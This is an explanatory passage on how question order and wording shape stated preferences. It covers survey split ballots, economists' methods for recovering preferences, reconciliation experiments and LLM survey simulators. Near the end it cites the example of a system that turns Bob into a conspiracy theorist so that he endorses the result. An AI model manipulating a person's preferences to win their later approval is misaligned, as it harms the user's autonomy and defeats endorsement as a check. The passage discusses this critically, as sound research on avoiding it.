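| 58%, as among consistent people | 58% |
| 80% | 66% |
| 100% | 73% |

A majority of the public favours yes only if more than about 36% of the switchers do. Switchers may not resemble everyone else, since committed defenders of press freedom and committed anti-communists would probably both answer consistently. Goldin and Reck applied their methods to company pension plans and found a strong relationship between how much the default affected employees and whether they preferred to enrol.

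One remedy is to compare switchers with consistent people of the same kind. In an invented example, half the public follows foreign news closely, and changing the question order raises support in that half from 64% to 70%. In the other half, support rises from 10% to 76%. The totals are still 37% and 73%. Among consistent people, 68% (64/94) favour yes in the first half, but only 29% (10/34) do in the second. If the switchers in each half resemble the consistent people in that half, about 49% of the whole public favours yes, which is no longer a majority. The estimate still depends on an assumption about switchers, but a narrower one.

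Goldin and Reck also suggest changing something that affects how consistent people are but not what they prefer, such as time pressure. Suppose 37% say yes under one framing and 73% under the other when people are hurried, and 45% and 68% do when they have more time. The extra time has made another 13% of people consistent, 8% who say yes and 5% who say no, so about 62% of this group favours yes. This is direct evidence about some of the people who switch when hurried. But 23% still switch with more time, and the estimate is wrong if thinking longer changed people's preferences instead of helping them to express them.

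The results become much less certain if question order shifts some people's answers in the opposite direction to most. If 10% would say yes when the communist question comes first but no after the American one, only 27% would say yes in both orders and 17% would say no in both. The share of consistent people in favour would then be 61%. With no limit on these opposite shifts, that share could be anywhere from 58% to 100%, and the share of the whole population in favour could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Even a majority for yes in both versions wouldn't show that most people consistently say yes. If 60% say yes to each version, as few as 20% might say yes to both, with the other 80% switching in one direction or the other.

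The third assumption fails when both versions share a bias. A respondent afraid of seeming sympathetic to communists could have said no in either order while privately thinking yes. If switchers have no real preference, there is none to estimate, so the 58% describes only the respondents who do have one.

### Averaging over wordings and orders

The simplest way to get a single figure is to average the results across versions, which gives 55% for the reporters. This counts half of the people whose answers switch between versions as favouring yes, which may be a fair description of people who are evenly torn but is arbitrary for anyone else.

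Goldin and Reck point out that averaging over two wordings pulls the result towards 50%, which could decide a referendum that needs more than a simple majority. Suppose 40% of voters would say yes to either wording, 24% would say no to either, and 36% would change their answer with the wording. Among consistent voters, 62.5% are in favour. If half the ballots carry each wording, 58% of all votes are in favour, and a measure that needs 60% fails.

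An average also depends on which versions the researcher includes. Adding a third version that produces 73% raises the average for the reporters from 55% to 61%, though nobody's opinion has changed. Bernheim and Rangel make a similar objection to following whichever choice a person makes in most contexts, because a researcher can always invent more variations of one context. Weighting contexts by how often people encounter them avoids this problem, but people may understand their options best in an unusual context.

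Averaging is easier to defend when the decision determines the weights. If a shop will show a product first to half its customers and second to the other half, the average over the two positions is the right forecast of sales, though not necessarily a measure of how much customers want the product.

### Choosing a better context

A researcher can instead rely on the context in which people are most likely to answer well. Bernheim and Rangel allow this when there is evidence, apart from the choice itself, that someone misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. This behavior is not evidence that the visitors want to be hit by a car. In a survey, a short comprehension test could justify setting aside answers from people who misread the question.

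This doesn't help with Ruth, who understood the reporter question both times. A common suggestion is to trust the answer she would give when well informed, unhurried and close to a real decision, but these conditions can conflict. For example, a voter in a polling booth is making a real decision but may be in a hurry. Bernheim and Rangel describe a similar conflict over timing, in which people may have more self-control when they choose in advance but a better sense of what they need when they choose in the moment.

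A well-informed answer also depends on how the person was informed. A briefing for Ruth would presumably mention American reporters in Russia, as the version that got 73% did. It might also mention the risk of spying or propaganda, and its writer would influence her answer by choosing what to include and what to put first. Even so, a balanced briefing may well be better than either original version.

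In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) consider designing AI systems to satisfy the preferences people would have if they knew more. They regard this as a partial solution because it works when new information corrects a false belief, but not when a person's values change, since the new values may be no better informed than the old ones. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that treating one set of preferences as the correct one requires a value judgement.

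### Showing people both of their answers

Another approach is to let the person resolve the conflict. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried this with 596 students at Cornell University, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Some choices appeared twice in different forms, such as a gamble shown once as a series of stages and once with the stages combined.

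When a student's choices conflicted, the researchers showed both on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same option in both or different ones. Students could change either choice, both or neither. About half the pairs students saw were already consistent, and changes to these pairs showed how often students changed their choices just because someone asked.

The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of their inconsistent choices but only 1.9% of their consistent ones. Their inconsistencies across different forms of the same choice fell from 22.4% of those possible at the start to 8.4% by the end of the second session.

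Students' choices generally became more consistent after they reconsidered them. The revisions didn't systematically make students more or less willing to take risks, though the estimates were noisy. Consistency didn't improve on one rule, which concerned whether outcomes that could have happened but no longer can should affect a choice. Students may have had a reason for treating those cases differently.

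Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose A over C. Adopting a rule had real consequences, because it could then be used to choose between lotteries for them. People adopted such rules about 85% of the time, but deliberately unappealing opposites only about 10% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing to whatever they were offered. Yet those who adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't.

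When people saw that their lottery choices broke a rule they had adopted, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict in place in just over a third. Nearly half of the violations therefore look like mistakes by the person's own standard.

Pressure to be consistent could account for some of the revisions. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), researchers have run only a handful of such experiments, and both main approaches involve some "education" or "preaching". In a shorter online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, people who scored lower on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to revise their choices to fit the rule. They may have made more careless mistakes, or they may have been more willing to go along with a rule. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people often kept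 breaking one such rule even after reading an argument for it.

Bernheim and Rangel object more fundamentally that asking people to choose between their own conflicting choices creates another context, and the answer may depend on how the researcher presents the conflict. Researchers need a reason to treat that answer as final, and asking people whether they accept it as final only creates yet another context. Reconciliation therefore can't prove what someone preferred all along, but this matters less if the aim is to find an answer the person will stand by after seeing the conflict.

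These experiments also concerned gambles, which have well-known rules of consistency. A rule of equal treatment would require Ruth to give both countries' reporters the same answer, but it wouldn't determine which answer. If the 46% revision rate applied to the reporter question, about 17% of the public would settle on one answer and 19% would still switch. The gambling results don't show how the 17% would divide between the two answers.

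### Averaging a simulator's prompts

A researcher using a simulator can run hundreds of versions of a question at little cost, so averaging the answers is attractive. Averaging removes much of the variation from arbitrary features of the prompt. But if the versions also differ in features that affect people's answers, averaging removes a real context effect too.

Here are invented results for a simulated public that answers the reporter question by letter:

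| Question order | "Yes" is option A | "Yes" is option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist question first | 27% | 47% | 37% |
| After the American question | 65% | 81% | 73% |

Averaging across each row removes the effect of the letters and leaves the 36-point effect of question order, which matches the 1948 survey. Averaging all four figures gives 55%, which matches neither group of respondents. The researcher should therefore average only over features that don't affect people's answers and report results separately for the others.

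Sorting the features requires evidence from people, such as a large split ballot, which can show whether a paraphrase changes their answers. Where nobody has run one, it is safer to report the results for each paraphrase, or at least their range. The range is also useful when the feature is clearly arbitrary, because an average can hide how unstable a model is, as it did when Kang swapped the answer letters.

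Choosing one neutral prompt doesn't avoid the problem. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested models' own preferences, not those of simulated people. The setting a model was working in changed its preferences much more than incidental changes to the prompt did. All five models shifted towards countries of the Global South when the task was about a vlog, and towards the Global North with a supposedly neutral prompt. The neutral prompt often produced an outlier rather than a result close to the average of the other settings.

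The economists' methods also work less well on simulators. If a simulated Ruth reverses her answer when the letters labelling the options change, Bernheim and Rangel's rule will leave her options unranked, even if the real Ruth is certain. Goldin and Reck's method treats a consistent answer as a real preference, but simulators often give the same wrong answer every time, as Park and colleagues' simulators did.

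A researcher could also show a simulator its two conflicting answers and ask it to reconcile them. Its response would be a prediction of what the simulated person would say after reflection. Testing these predictions would require asking real people to reconcile the same conflicting answers.

### One answer, a distribution or an answer for each context

Two of the imaginary people from the memory-erasing example show what different kinds of report leave out. B says yes to the question about communist reporters 3% of the time when it comes first and 96% of the time when it follows the one about American reporters. C says yes half the time in either order. Suppose a simulator predicts both of them perfectly.

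| Form of the report | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | No, by a tiny margin | Yes or no, equally good |
| One distribution over both orders | About 50% yes | 50% yes |
| A distribution for each order | 3% and 96% yes | 50% and 50% yes |

The single distribution is less misleading than the single answer, but it makes B and C look the same. Only the last form shows that B's answer can be predicted from the context. Someone who uses it to guess B's answers will be right about 96% of the time, compared with about half the time for someone who always guesses the same answer.

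A single answer is enough when the context is fixed and someone has to act on the best guess, such as when a company wants to know which button a customer will press on an existing page. For a population's opinions, a distribution of answers for each context is better, because single best guesses make people look more alike than they are. If nobody knows which context will apply, the report should give the results for each context before any average, so that readers can choose their own weights.

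A percentage also doesn't show whether the person is undecided or the persona contains too little information. A simulator could add an estimate of how much the context matters, such as a 30% chance that changing the question order would change the person's answer. Researchers could check these estimates by asking one group of people both versions and another group the same version twice, to measure how often answers change even when the order doesn't.

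Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of choice in which predicting a single distribution of answers would often be a mistake. In their model, people first evaluate the options by several values, such as political freedom and material security. They then weigh those values in a way that depends on the context, which may leave some options unranked, and finally they decide. A simulator built this way could report that Ruth cares about both fairness and security, and that the question order changes which one counts for more. That would be more useful than a percentage to someone writing a new question, but the system would have to infer the values correctly, and a person's choices alone may not contain enough information for that.

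### When to ask the person

Whether a system should ask depends on how likely its prediction is to be wrong and how much an error would cost. If p is the chance that the prediction matches the answer the person would give, L the loss from a mismatch and c the cost of asking, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose an assistant is 80% sure what its user wants, and an interruption costs the user the equivalent of $2. For a purchase where a mistake would cost $5, the expected loss is $1, so the assistant should go ahead. For a flight where a mistake would cost $400, the expected loss is $80, and it should ask.

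The formula assumes that the person's reply will settle the matter. It will if Ruth would always give the same answer and the system just doesn't know which, because one question will reveal it. If her answer depends on the context, the wording of the system's question may determine her reply. The system should then ask in terms as close as possible to those of the actual decision, or show her both versions and let her answer that it depends. If she is undecided in every context, she can still make a decision, but the system shouldn't record it as a lasting preference and apply it elsewhere.

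Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make similar recommendations for AI assistants. They say a good assistant doesn't assume, without good reason, that a preference expressed in one context applies in another. When a choice is hard because a person's values conflict, the assistant should help the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best.

Asking people what they prefer also carries a risk, because, as Kanwal and Tran stress, it helps form their preferences. One safeguard they propose is reflective endorsement, which rules out plans that the person would later regret more than slightly. But a system could pass this test by changing the person. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist but would be glad to be one after a system had made him one. If only Bob's final opinion counts, the system has an incentive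 to manipulate him.

Kanwal and Tran therefore want limits on how far a system may shift a person's preferences and beliefs, in addition to the person's endorsement afterwards. For a question like the one about reporters, a modest precaution would be to record Ruth's first answer before the system explains anything, and to randomize which consideration it mentions first. If people's final answers depend on that order, the system is still influencing the answers it was supposed to find out.
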